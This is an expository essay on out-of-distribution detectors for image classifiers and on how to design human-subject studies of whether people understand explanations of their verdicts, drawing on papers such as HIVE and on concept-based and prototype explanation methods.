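# Testing whether people understand explanations of out-of-distribution detectors

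## What an OOD detector decides and how its decisions are explained

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. If the list contains fifty animals, the classifier has to return one of those fifty names even for a photograph of a kitchen, and it may do so with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a second program that flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data, so that the classifier can abstain or a person can take over.

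Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* that when a system abstains, somebody can be denied a service or a human can have to do the work. They add that in a field such as medical imaging, it is important to know why the system declined to answer. Several research groups have built explanations of these decisions for human readers. Testing whether readers understand them requires being precise about what the detector decides.

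### Inputs, scores and verdicts

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. The classifier whose inputs the detector checks is its paired classifier. For each input *x*, the detector computes a single number, the score *S(x)*, and compares it with a threshold γ:

$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

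A higher score means the input is more like the training data. The detector's output is its verdict, and flagging an input means giving it the verdict OOD.

Detectors flag some ID inputs and accept some OOD ones, and the second error is common. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as OOD. At the threshold where their detector accepted 95% of the known digits, it also accepted 44.26% of the unknown ones. A person who could tell known digits from unknown ones perfectly, and expected the detector to flag only the unknown ones, would mispredict its decision on more than four in ten of them. On ImageNet-200, a benchmark of photographs in 200 classes, the same method accepted about a third of OOD images at the equivalent threshold, and the eight standard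 methods in the comparison accepted between 35% and 67%.

An input can differ from the training data because it shows a new kind of object, which researchers call semantic shift. An example is an 8 given to a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 5. An input can also show a known kind of object with a changed appearance, such as a 3 in very unusual handwriting, which is called covariate shift. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on a detector's flag, because the classifier has no correct answer for the 8 but may well be right about the 3.

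In most experiments, the source of an image determines whether it counts as OOD. For example, Choi and colleagues took their ID images from a collection of fifty animal classes and their OOD test images from collections of places, scenes and textures. A picture from the places collection counts as OOD regardless of what it shows.

### How detectors compute the score

Two widely used detectors work from the classifier's logits, the numbers (one per class) that the classifier computes just before it names a class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector uses the largest of these probabilities as its score. With *z*ₖ for the logit of class *k*:

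$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The energy detector skips the division and takes the logarithm of the sum, a quantity known as log-sum-exp:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

(Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, with the sign chosen so that higher scores mean ID.)

The two formulas look similar, but they can disagree about the same input. Take a classifier with three classes and two inputs, and set the thresholds at 0.9 for MSP and 4 for energy:

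| Logits | MSP score | MSP verdict | Energy score | Energy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | ID | 6.01 | ID |
| (3, −2, −3) | 0.991 | ID | 3.01 | OOD |

The second row of logits is the first row with 3 subtracted from each number. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the MSP score stays the same, while the energy score falls by 3. In general, the energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the MSP score. When the classifier is nearly certain, that logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score is close to the largest logit. MSP therefore measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, while energy is sensitive to how strong the evidence for any class is.

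Someone who knows only that a detector flags unfamiliar inputs cannot work out whether it will flag the second input. They also need to know which detector is running and what its threshold is, because both inputs would pass at an energy threshold of 3.

Other detectors measure distances in feature space instead of using the logits. Features are the numbers the network uses internally to represent an input, usually taken from a late layer, and similar inputs tend to have similar features. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) describes the main variants. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the input is from the centre of each class and assumes that the features of a class follow a normal distribution. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure how far the input is from the closest training examples, without making that assumption. Both kinds flag an input that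 is too far away, even if the classifier is confident about it.

### Heatmaps

The most familiar explanation format is the heatmap, a colour overlay on the input image in which stronger colour marks the regions that influenced the output most. A heatmap of a detector has to trace the detector's score back to the pixels. Tracing the paired classifier's output instead would explain something different, such as why the classifier chose "collie" over "horse".

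Choi and colleagues doubt that heatmaps suit this task, citing earlier evidence that the maps may not look different for ID and OOD inputs. A more basic problem is that a heatmap can only colour what is in the picture, but an input may get a low score because something is missing from it. Heatmap methods come from many authors, and researchers have repeatedly tested them on people, though mostly as explanations of classifiers.

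### Comparison with what is usual for the class

Some newer formats show the user how the model represents a normal input of the predicted class, so the user can see where the new input differs. Choi and colleagues do this with a bar chart of concepts, where a concept is a direction in the classifier's internal features that should match something a person can name.

To build the chart, the method measures how strongly each patch of the image points along a concept's direction and takes the largest value as the image's concept score. The ID profile is the average of these scores over all inputs that the detector correctly accepted as ID for one predicted class. The method then ranks the concepts by how much each contributes to reproducing the detector's decisions for that class, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The user sees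 the top-ranked concepts (five in the published dolphin example), each with one bar for the ID profile and one for the current input. Sample image patches illustrate the most important concepts.

For images that the classifier labels "collie", the two leading concepts are "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The method learns its concepts without human labels, so the researchers named them by interpreting the sample patches, and another viewer might interpret the patches differently. The chart is simple to use in principle, because the detector should accept an input whose bars resemble the profile and flag one whose bars differ strongly from it.

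Choi and colleagues discuss two errors that show what a user can and cannot learn from such a chart. In one, the energy detector accepted an image from the places collection that counted as OOD. The chart explains this error well, because the image scored as high on "furry dog skin" as a typical collie, and it does contain such fur. In the other, the detector flagged a photograph of a horse, although horses were among the training classes. The classifier had mistaken the horse for a collie, so the chart compared it with the collie profile and the bars did not match. A user could correctly predict the flag from that chart and still wrongly believe that the classifier had not been trained on this kind of animal. Choi and colleagues report that detectors fail most often because the paired classifier misbehaves, so errors like the horse are unlikely to be rare.

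The chart's bars come from the classifier's features and don't show the detector's score or threshold, so the user also has to judge how much mismatch is enough for a flag. Choi and colleagues evaluated the format with two computed measures, detection completeness and concept separability, and did not test it on people. They write in their appendix that a human-subject study is the ultimate test of an explanation, but is harder to design for detectors than for classifiers.

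*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) presented Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a format in which the detector and its explanation use the same numbers. PCX first measures each concept's relevance, or how much it contributed to the class the model predicted. This filters out concepts that are present in an image but don't affect the prediction. For every class, PCX collects the relevance values of the training images and fits a set of Gaussian clusters to them. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which represents a typical way for the model to arrive at that class. For example, one prototype for "flamingo" represents flamingos standing in water. The detector's score is the log-likelihood of the new input under the clusters of its predicted class.

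The user sees the input next to a training image that represents the closest prototype. Each of the main concepts is shown with its relevance in per cent, a heatmap of where it appears and some sample patches. In the flamingo example, water contributes 2 percentage points more to the prediction than it does in the prototype, and red colour contributes 3 points less. The user can therefore see when a feature is missing. The appendix to the preprint of *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) contains a similar example of an ostrich behind a fence. The model recognised the ostrich, but the image received a low likelihood because the fence was highly relevant and concepts for the shape of the head were missing.

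PCX can also explain why a detector missed an OOD image. In one case, the detector accepted a blurred image from an unrelated collection of scenes as ID, with the label "Windsor tie". The comparison showed that a "blur" concept was highly relevant to both the image and one of the tie prototypes, because many training images of ties have low resolution. An expert might use this to repair the model, but it is much less obvious whether a layperson would guess that the detector treats a blurry photograph of something else as a normal tie.

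The score depends on more than the size of the differences on the screen. The likelihood weighs each difference by how much the concept normally varies within the class, and it also accounts for unusual combinations of concepts. Suppose that two concepts vary independently. A deviation of 2 points on a concept with a standard deviation of 2 points adds 1 to the squared distance that lowers the likelihood, while a deviation of 0.5 points on a concept with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25. A user who looks for the largest difference would pick the first concept, although the second lowers the likelihood more. Dreyer and colleagues mention that the display could include this information, but their main examples show the plain differences.

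PCX is a reasonably good detector. With classifiers for bird species, it separated ID from OOD images better than MSP, energy and Mahalanobis did, but the energy detector did slightly better with two more general image collections. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the explanations with computed metrics, such as how much removing the most relevant concepts changes the model's output, and report no test on people.

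### Comparison with training examples

The remaining formats show the user training images. In STOOD-X, by Sevillano-García and colleagues, the detector finds the training images closest to the new input in feature space (500 of them in the main experiments), using the class that the model predicted. It then compares two sets of distances, those from the new input to these neighbours and those from the neighbours to their own neighbours. The two sets should be similar if the input belongs to the distribution. To check this, the detector applies the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which works on ranks and assumes no particular distribution, and uses the p-value as the score.

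The user sees the input beside its two nearest training images, with a separate heatmap for each of the three features most present in them. An ordinary test photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, received a score of 52%. In both the photograph and its neighbours, the first heatmap highlighted the fish, the second a man's head and the third the background. A photograph that the model classified as a fox received 2%. Its heatmap for the fox-face feature highlighted a stone, and its clearest similarity to its neighbours was that they also had stones in the background.

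The percentage score is a p-value, the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the input did belong to the training distribution. Sevillano-García and colleagues instead describe it as indicating how likely the input is to belong. A score of 52% means that the test found nothing unusual, but a user could easily misread it as roughly even odds that the input belongs. The two neighbours shown to the user are also a very small sample of the 500 that determine the score.

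The preprint demonstrates the explanations on the tench and the fox but does not test them on people. The abstract of the journal version, *STOOD-X* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2026), again describes the visual explanations as user-friendly. It mentions experiments on benchmark datasets and network architectures but no user study.

Stoica and colleagues build their detector on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give a different answer, so the distance to it indicates how close the input lies to the boundary between two classes. Their score averages this distance over all the classes that the model did not predict:

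$$S(x) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{y \neq \hat{y}} \frac{\lVert c_y - z \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, *ŷ* the predicted class, *z* the input's position in feature space, *c*ᵧ its counterfactual in class *y*, and μ the average position of the training data. A low score means the input lies close to the boundaries, and the detector flags it.

The explanation consists of rows of training images. The first row holds the nearest like neighbours, the closest images from the predicted class. The rows below hold the nearest unlike neighbours, the closest images from each of the other classes, ordered by distance. In the published example, the network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classifies an 8 as a 3. The closest 3s do not look much like the input, and some 2s are closer to it in feature space than any of the 3s.

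This display resembles the one from STOOD-X, but users have to read it differently. In STOOD-X, a long distance to images of the predicted class suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, while in the counterfactual method a short distance to the other classes does. Someone used to one display could misread the other.

Stoica and colleagues claim that the neighbours help people tell a new class from a known class with unusual features, and that the method reduces users' over-reliance on the model's prediction. They tested neither claim on people and name user studies as future work.

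### What a test on people can ask

In most tests of understanding, people predict a system's output. In forward simulation, they predict the output on new inputs, such as whether the energy detector will flag the next photograph labelled "collie". In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if the input were edited, such as whether the ostrich would get a different verdict without the fence. Reliance is whether a person accepts or overrides a system's output when making a decision. For example, a doctor who sees a flag but uses the classifier's answer anyway overrides the detector.

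The first claim by Stoica and colleagues is about how people judge the input itself. A person could recognise the 8 as a new kind of digit and still not know whether the detector will flag it. Their second claim is about reliance, and evidence for it would have to come from the decisions people make with and without seeing the neighbours.

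## Why study methods made for classifiers transfer poorly

Researchers have often tested explanations of classifiers on people, and reusing their study designs for detectors would save a lot of work. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 papers with user studies of model explanations from five years of leading conferences. Of these, 25 measured understanding with an objective test, such as having people predict the model's output. Two designs from 2022, both for image classifiers, are especially well developed, but they are difficult to apply to a detector.

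### The HIVE tasks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods for image classifiers in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match regions of the image to small patches of training images that the model uses to represent a class. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

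In the agreement task, participants see an image, the model's prediction and an explanation, and rate on a four-point scale how confident they are that the prediction is correct. Each participant rates ten images, five of which the model got wrong. Participants tended to believe the model whether it was right or wrong. With GradCAM heatmaps for bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

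In the distinction task, participants see an image with four explanations, each for a different class, and pick the class they think is correct. If the model classified the image correctly, the explanations are for its top four classes. If it did not, they are for its top three classes and the true class. Someone who guesses gets 25% right. The results for the two heatmap methods were:

| Method and images | Model was correct | Model was wrong |
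|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 38.4% | 26.0% |

These eight numbers average about 40%. Participants did reasonably well when the model was right, but they were close to guessing when it was wrong, which is when a user most needs help.

Participants in the heatmap studies also had to pick the class they thought the model had predicted, which is forward simulation with the explanation in view. This should have been easy with BagNet, because it always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap. On birds, participants still identified the model's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong.

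Kim and colleagues did not show the class names, because people could otherwise read the answer off the label. They also compared the results with chance instead of with a group that saw no explanations, because without labels or explanations such a group could only have guessed.

Researchers still use guessing tests of this kind. Bilgiç and colleagues (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026) evaluated explanations of a classifier by having 200 participants guess the class or answer "None of them".

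### Learning to predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations teach people something they can still use once the explanations are gone. Participants studied five images, each shown with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images shown without explanations. They did this three times, so they had studied 15 examples by the last test.

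Colin and colleagues left explanations out of the test because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. For example, if a heatmap were red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict the model's output perfectly without understanding the model.

They then compared these participants with a group that had studied the same images and predictions without explanations:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

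Here *f(x)* is the model's output, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who studied *K* examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is a person who studied them without explanations. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. A third group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and were unrelated to the model. This checked whether people do better merely because a heatmap makes them pay more attention.

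The experiments tested six heatmap methods in three settings with 1,150 participants. In the first setting, a classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last test, participants without explanations predicted the classifier's answers correctly 62.9% of the time, and those who had studied GradCAM heatmaps did so 84.1% of the time, which gives a Utility of 1.34. The group with unrelated heatmaps did slightly worse than the group with none.

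Explanations also helped with leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart, though the effect was smaller. In the last setting, the model often confused two species of fox, and none of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on but not which features it detects there. The highlighted regions of the two foxes looked much alike, so knowing where those regions were did not help people.

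This design looks promising for detectors. Colin and colleagues used only two-class problems, to keep the task manageable, and they note that any classification problem can be turned into "target class or other". A detector already has only two verdicts, so a researcher could run the procedure on it unchanged, but it is less clear whether the results would mean the same thing.

### The argument of Choi and colleagues

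Choi and colleagues briefly explain in their appendix why they expect human studies to be harder for detectors than for classifiers. They argue that a user who sees a classifier predict "collie" can guess which features should support the prediction, such as long fur and a narrow snout, and compare this guess with the explanation. If the explanation highlights the grass instead, the user has a reason to doubt the classifier.

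The next premise is that an OOD verdict concerns a whole distribution. A kitchen, a blurred photograph and an unknown animal can all be OOD, so no particular features support "out-of-distribution" in the way that fur supports "collie". To assess the verdict, the user has to check whether the input belongs to the natural distribution of any concept, which requires a mental picture of everything that counts as normal.

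The last premise is that researchers can probe this mental picture only by showing people a few individual inputs, which may not reveal whether the picture as a whole is accurate. Choi and colleagues conclude that designing a thorough test would be a research project of its own, and they do not attempt it.

A user might want to know whether an input is OOD or whether the detector will flag it, and the argument conflates the two. Only the first depends directly on the distribution. Someone who could see the logits could always predict whether the energy detector would flag an input, without knowing anything about the training data. But in practice users see images, not logits, so they have to rely on some idea of what the detector treats as normal, and the argument still applies to them.

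### How much a few examples leave out

It is easy to calculate how much a small sample misses. Suppose that 3% of normal collie photographs show a collie with its fur clipped short. The probability that a random sample of 20 photographs contains no clipped collie is

$$(1 - 0.03)^{20} \approx 0.54$$

So more than half of such samples would contain no input of this kind. The table gives the same probability for other cases. The column for 15 examples matches the number participants had studied by the last test in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

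| Share of normal data | Missing from 15 examples | Missing from 20 examples | Missing from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| 3% | 63% | 54% | 5% |
| 1% | 86% | 82% | 37% |

A study would need 99 random examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one clipped collie. Real data usually contain many rare kinds of input. If ten kinds each made up 3% of the data, a random sample of 20 would miss between five and six of them on average.

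This affects the test questions as much as the examples people learn from. Suppose participants wrongly believe the detector flags every clipped collie. A test with 20 randomly chosen collie photographs has a 54% chance of including no clipped collies, in which case participants could get a perfect score despite their mistake.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing examples deliberately instead of at random. But they can only choose rare kinds of examples that they already know about, and people often use detectors to catch kinds that nobody has thought to look for.

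An explanation can also summarise more data than a person could look at. The ID profile in Choi and colleagues' bar chart is one such summary. But because it is an average, it can hide a rare kind just as a small sample can. Suppose that ordinary collies score 10 on "furry dog skin", clipped collies score 2, and the detector accepts both. The bar for the profile would then be at

$$0.97 \times 10 + 0.03 \times 2 = 9.76$$

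A user who sees a clipped collie's score of 2 next to a profile average of 9.76 would reasonably expect the detector to flag the dog, but it doesn't. Showing the spread of scores as well as the average would help, though users still couldn't tell from it that the low scores belong to one recognisable kind of dog.

### Classifiers have hidden boundaries too

The calculation applies to classifiers as well. Study participants never see the full boundary between "husky" and "wolf", and 20 examples are just as likely to miss a rare kind of husky. Colin and colleagues' participants still learned to predict that classifier from 15 examples, because its behaviour mostly followed a short rule about the background. With the two foxes, the heatmaps showed no such rule, and the same number of examples did not help. The number of examples matters less than whether the system's behaviour fits a rule that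 people can learn from them, and some detectors might follow such a rule.

Still, a detector has to deal with a wider range of inputs. The husky study could test people on more huskies and wolves, since those are the two classes the model has to tell apart. There is no comparable collection of everything that is OOD. If a researcher takes all the OOD images from a collection of places, people might learn within 15 examples that the detector flags buildings. They would then do very well on more pictures of places but might have no idea what the detector does with a fox or a stuffed toy. Their score would apply only to that collection, and there is no obvious way to draw a representative sample of other OOD inputs.

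### Asking whether an input is typical of its class

A better reply to Choi and colleagues is that users don't need a picture of the whole distribution. Formats such as the bar chart compare the input only with a profile of its predicted class. The user then only has to judge whether the input is, for example, a typical collie, and most people have expectations about collies. This restores much of what Choi and colleagues say is missing, because the user can again guess the relevant features and compare the guess with the explanation.

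Recent work on medical images gives this reply some support. The detector that Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* is built around the predicted class. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal features into many components, to find the 20 components most active for each class. For a new input, the detector adds a combination of these components to the features and measures how much the logit of the predicted class changes. The logit changes little when the input already fits the class, so the detector flags inputs that produce a large change.

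Chhetri and colleagues then asked a clinical expert to look at groups of images with the same predicted class, without knowing which were OOD. The expert named what the ID images had in common, such as the opening of the pylorus at the lower end of the stomach. The expert also picked out the OOD image and noted that it lacked the features typical of the class.

The result comes from one expert, and Chhetri and colleagues describe it as qualitative. They had also selected OOD images in which the components of the predicted class were almost inactive, which probably made the images easier to spot. More importantly, the expert judged the images, not the detector. The features the expert named come from endoscopy, and on the endoscopy images the detector accepted 55% of OOD inputs at the threshold where it accepted 95% of ID ones, so an expert who recognised every OOD image and expected the detector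 to flag it would have been wrong more than half the time.

Kim and colleagues came close to testing the same question with laypeople. In a variant of the agreement task, reported in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, participants also saw three example images of the predicted class, so they could check whether the new image looked like a member of it. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points with GradCAM and 7.1 with BagNet, but most of the gain came from correct predictions. For incorrect predictions, the average gain was 1.4 points with GradCAM and 4.6 with BagNet. On birds, participants still accepted 63.2% of the incorrect predictions shown with a GradCAM heatmap.

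The result suggests that a few examples help people confirm that an image belongs to a class more than they help them notice that it doesn't. But many OOD inputs would be more obvious than the difference between two bird species, which is hard for a layperson to see.

A model's similarity scores can also differ from people's judgments. ProtoTree scores how closely a region of the image matches a patch from the training data, and Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the same pairs. The ratings were almost unrelated to the scores, with a correlation of 0.06. If a detector's features work in a similar way, a collie that looks typical to people may not score as typical.

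Some detectors don't measure typicality. Suppose a photograph shows a typical collie next to a typical horse, and the classifier gives both classes a logit of 6 and a third class a logit of 0. The MSP score is about 0.50 because the two classes share the probability, so an MSP detector with a threshold of 0.9 flags the photograph. The energy score is 6.69, so an energy detector with a threshold of 4 accepts it. A user who predicts the detectors' decisions from whether the collie is typical would be right about the energy detector and wrong about the MSP detector.

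The reply is weakest when the predicted class is wrong, as with the horse that the classifier mistook for a collie. "Is this a typical collie?" correctly leads the user to expect a flag, but for a reason unrelated to whether horses were in the training data. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing such an image with the profile for "horse" instead. When they did, the horse was unusual for that class too. The key concepts for "horse" included "round brown body", and the researchers propose adding horses with black and white hair to the training data. A user who sees only the comparison with collies could not learn this.

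If the input shows a new kind of object, there is no correct profile to switch to. A classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 5 has to label an 8 as one of those digits. If it picks 3, a user asked "Is this a typical 3?" will sensibly say no and predict that the detector will reject the image. Detectors often accept such digits, so this prediction is often wrong even though the user has judged the image correctly.

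A study that asks participants whether an input is typical of its predicted class also has to show them that class. Participants can then spot some errors without using the explanation, which is the problem Kim and colleagues avoided by hiding labels. For example, anyone can see that "collie" is the wrong label for a photograph of a kitchen.

### Only two verdicts

The distinction task depends on having several classes to choose from. A classifier computes a logit for each class, so a researcher can make a heatmap for each of four classes and ask participants which one is right. Because a detector computes only a single score, heatmaps of the evidence for "ID" and for "OOD" would both trace that same score back to the pixels. One would be the other with its colours reversed, so showing both would add no information.

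Bar charts have a similar problem. A study could show people an input's concept scores against the profiles of four classes and ask them to choose between the profiles, but this would test whether they can find the predicted class, not whether they can tell if the detector accepts the input.

With two answers, guessing also becomes more successful. Suppose that a participant knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest. With *m* possible answers, the expected score is

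$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{m}$$

This gives 40% with four answers, which is also the average in the distinction task, and 60% with two. The same knowledge puts the participant 15 points above chance with four answers but only 10 with two, so it is harder to tell knowledge from luck in a study with two answers.

A study could restore the four answer choices by varying the inputs instead of the explanations. Participants could see four images that the classifier labelled "collie" and pick the one that the detector flagged. Chhetri and colleagues gave their expert a similar task, except that the expert looked for the OOD image. But participants could pick the strangest of four images without knowing the detector's threshold, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they could tell whether the detector would flag an image shown alone. They could also succeed by relying on their own sense of what looks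 odd.

The agreement task is easier to adapt because it needs only one verdict at a time. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants saw product images with an anomaly detector's prediction and an explanation, and answered whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. Anomaly detectors are closely related to OOD detectors and flag unusual inputs, such as images of damaged products. The researchers counted an explanation as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right.

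A weakness of this measure is that a participant who believes every prediction and calls every explanation helpful will give an "effective" response whenever the detector is right. With such participants, a detector with 90% accuracy would get an effectiveness of 90%, whatever its explanations looked like. HIVE's results suggest that such participants are common. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by making half of the predictions wrong, so that believing everything gives an effectiveness of only 50%.

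The agreement task also measures whether people can tell if the verdict is correct, not whether they can predict it. Someone could judge correctness well by recognising damaged products, without knowing how the detector works.

### Edited inputs

Researchers can also edit an input and ask people how the output will change. For a classifier, they might cover the snow behind a husky and ask whether the output will still be "wolf". With a detector, the edit itself can make the input OOD.

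The ostrich image received a low likelihood partly because of the fence in front of the bird. A researcher might cover the fence with a grey patch and ask participants whether the detector will now accept the image. Suppose the original score was 3, the threshold is 4, and removing the fence would add 2. If the grey patch also lowers the score by 1.5 because the training data contain nothing like it, the new score is 3.5 and the detector still flags the image. A participant who correctly understood the role of the fence would predict that the detector accepts the image, and the researcher would mark that answer as wrong.

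Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that many explanation methods for classifiers grey out, blur or add noise to parts of an image to see how the output changes. All of these edits can produce images unlike the training data. Replacing those parts with content from a generative model gives more realistic images, but doesn't guarantee that they belong to the original distribution.

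Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate the problem for classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* with a hypothetical language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how important the word "great" is, a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and records how far the model's confidence falls. But the model never saw the mask symbol in training, so its output for that symbol depends largely on its random starting values and other settings. Two versions of the model might both give "great" a confidence of 0.98, while one gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The measured importance of "great" would then be 0.48 for the first and 0.08 for the second, although both may have learned the same thing about the word.

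Hase and colleagues accept that the measurement correctly records what a given model does with the masked input. They object that people take the result to show what the model learned from data, which it mostly doesn't in this case.

Both papers offer remedies that work for classifiers, but neither remedy transfers well to detectors. Hase and colleagues train the model on masked inputs alongside the normal ones, so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six text datasets. But a detector's training data define what counts as ID. Adding images with grey patches would lead the detector to treat grey patches as normal, so the study would test people's understanding of a different detector.

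Qiu and colleagues instead estimate how likely each edited image is to come from the original distribution and multiply the classifier's output by this "inlier score", so edits that produce strange images count for less. But they compute the inlier score with an OOD detection method. Using it to correct an explanation of a detector would mean adjusting one detector's score for the edited image with another's, and the two scores could differ for the same reasons that the study is meant to explain.

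Some edits are meant to change the verdict. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) explains an OOD verdict by changing the input until it resembles the training data. Its example is a classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is unfamiliar in both colour and shape. Changing its colour to blue brings it closer to the training data but leaves it OOD, and changing its shape to a circle as well makes it ID. Making the changes one at a time shows a user how much each contributes.

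A study could ask participants which change would get the hexagon accepted. The researcher would first have to run the detector on every edited input. Keshtmand and colleagues require only that an edited input be closer to the training data than the original was, so the detector may still reject it. They tested the method with computed measures on tabular data, where realistic edits are easier to make than in photographs.

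Using real inputs avoids artificial edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examines how well language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour. It uses existing dataset entries that differ from the original in only a few features, because freely generated edits often drift away from the natural distribution of the data. For images, Stoica and colleagues similarly use the closest training images from other classes as counterfactuals, so they don't need to train a separate generative model.

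Real photographs give the researcher less control, because two of them usually differ in several ways at once. If the detector flags one and accepts the other, the researcher can't be sure which difference was responsible. For the ostrich, the cleanest solution may be to photograph the same bird from the same angle with and without the fence, and to record whether the detector flags each picture before showing them to anyone.

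## What a study of understanding has to measure

A researcher can run the detector in advance and mark participants correct if they predict its verdict. The researcher could also score them on whether they correctly predict if the input came from another distribution, or if the classifier got it wrong. These three answers often differ for the same image, so a participant's score means little unless the researcher specifies which one counted as correct.

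### The verdict, the origin and the classifier's answer

The table shows how the three differ for six images, all of which the classifier labelled "collie". The horse and the scene with fur are the two detection errors that Choi and colleagues discuss, and the other four images are hypothetical.

| Image | Detector's verdict | Origin | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collie | ID | ID | Right |
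| Horse | OOD | ID | Wrong |
| Scene with fur in it | ID | OOD | Wrong |
| Collie beside a horse (MSP detector) | OOD | ID | Right |
| Drawing of a collie | OOD | OOD | Right |
| Kitchen | OOD | OOD | Wrong |

A participant who knew which images were OOD and expected the detector to flag them would correctly predict only three of the six verdicts. A participant who knew which images the classifier got wrong and expected the detector to flag those would also get only three right.

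These six images exaggerate the problem, but it affects ordinary test sets too. The classifier that Choi and colleagues used labels 92.13% of its 3,772 ID test images correctly. The other 300 or so still count as ID even though the classifier gets them wrong. If the detector flags one of these as OOD, it is wrong about where the image came from but may save the user from a mistake.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong and keep the ones it gets right, wherever they come from. They call this evaluation human-centric, although it involves no participants. It uses existing human labels for the images as a stand-in for what people expect.

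The choice of standard can reverse a comparison between detectors. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector that uses the classifier's gradients, on a network trained on ImageNet. They measured how many OOD images each detector accepted at the threshold where it accepted 95% of ID images. MSP did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all the validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. Similarly, in a study of two explanation formats, one could come out ahead when the researcher scores participants on the verdict, and the other when the score depends on the classifier's answer.

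A researcher has to distinguish a detector's verdict from an input's origin because the two do not always match. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that improving the usual methods will not remove the mismatch, because they measure something other than origin. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which class to choose.

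In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing would score 0.5. The network never had to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

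Detectors also often mistake ID images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes classifiers uncertain about them even though they are clearly ID. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with OOD images, the logit-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of OOD images. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and a more flexible method might do better. But an ordinary detector has no OOD images to learn from, so it would probably do worse than either.

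Logit-based detectors are partly justified under the standard that Zhu and colleagues propose. If the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, it makes sense to flag images that the classifier is uncertain about. This misses mistakes the classifier makes with confidence, which are also common. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

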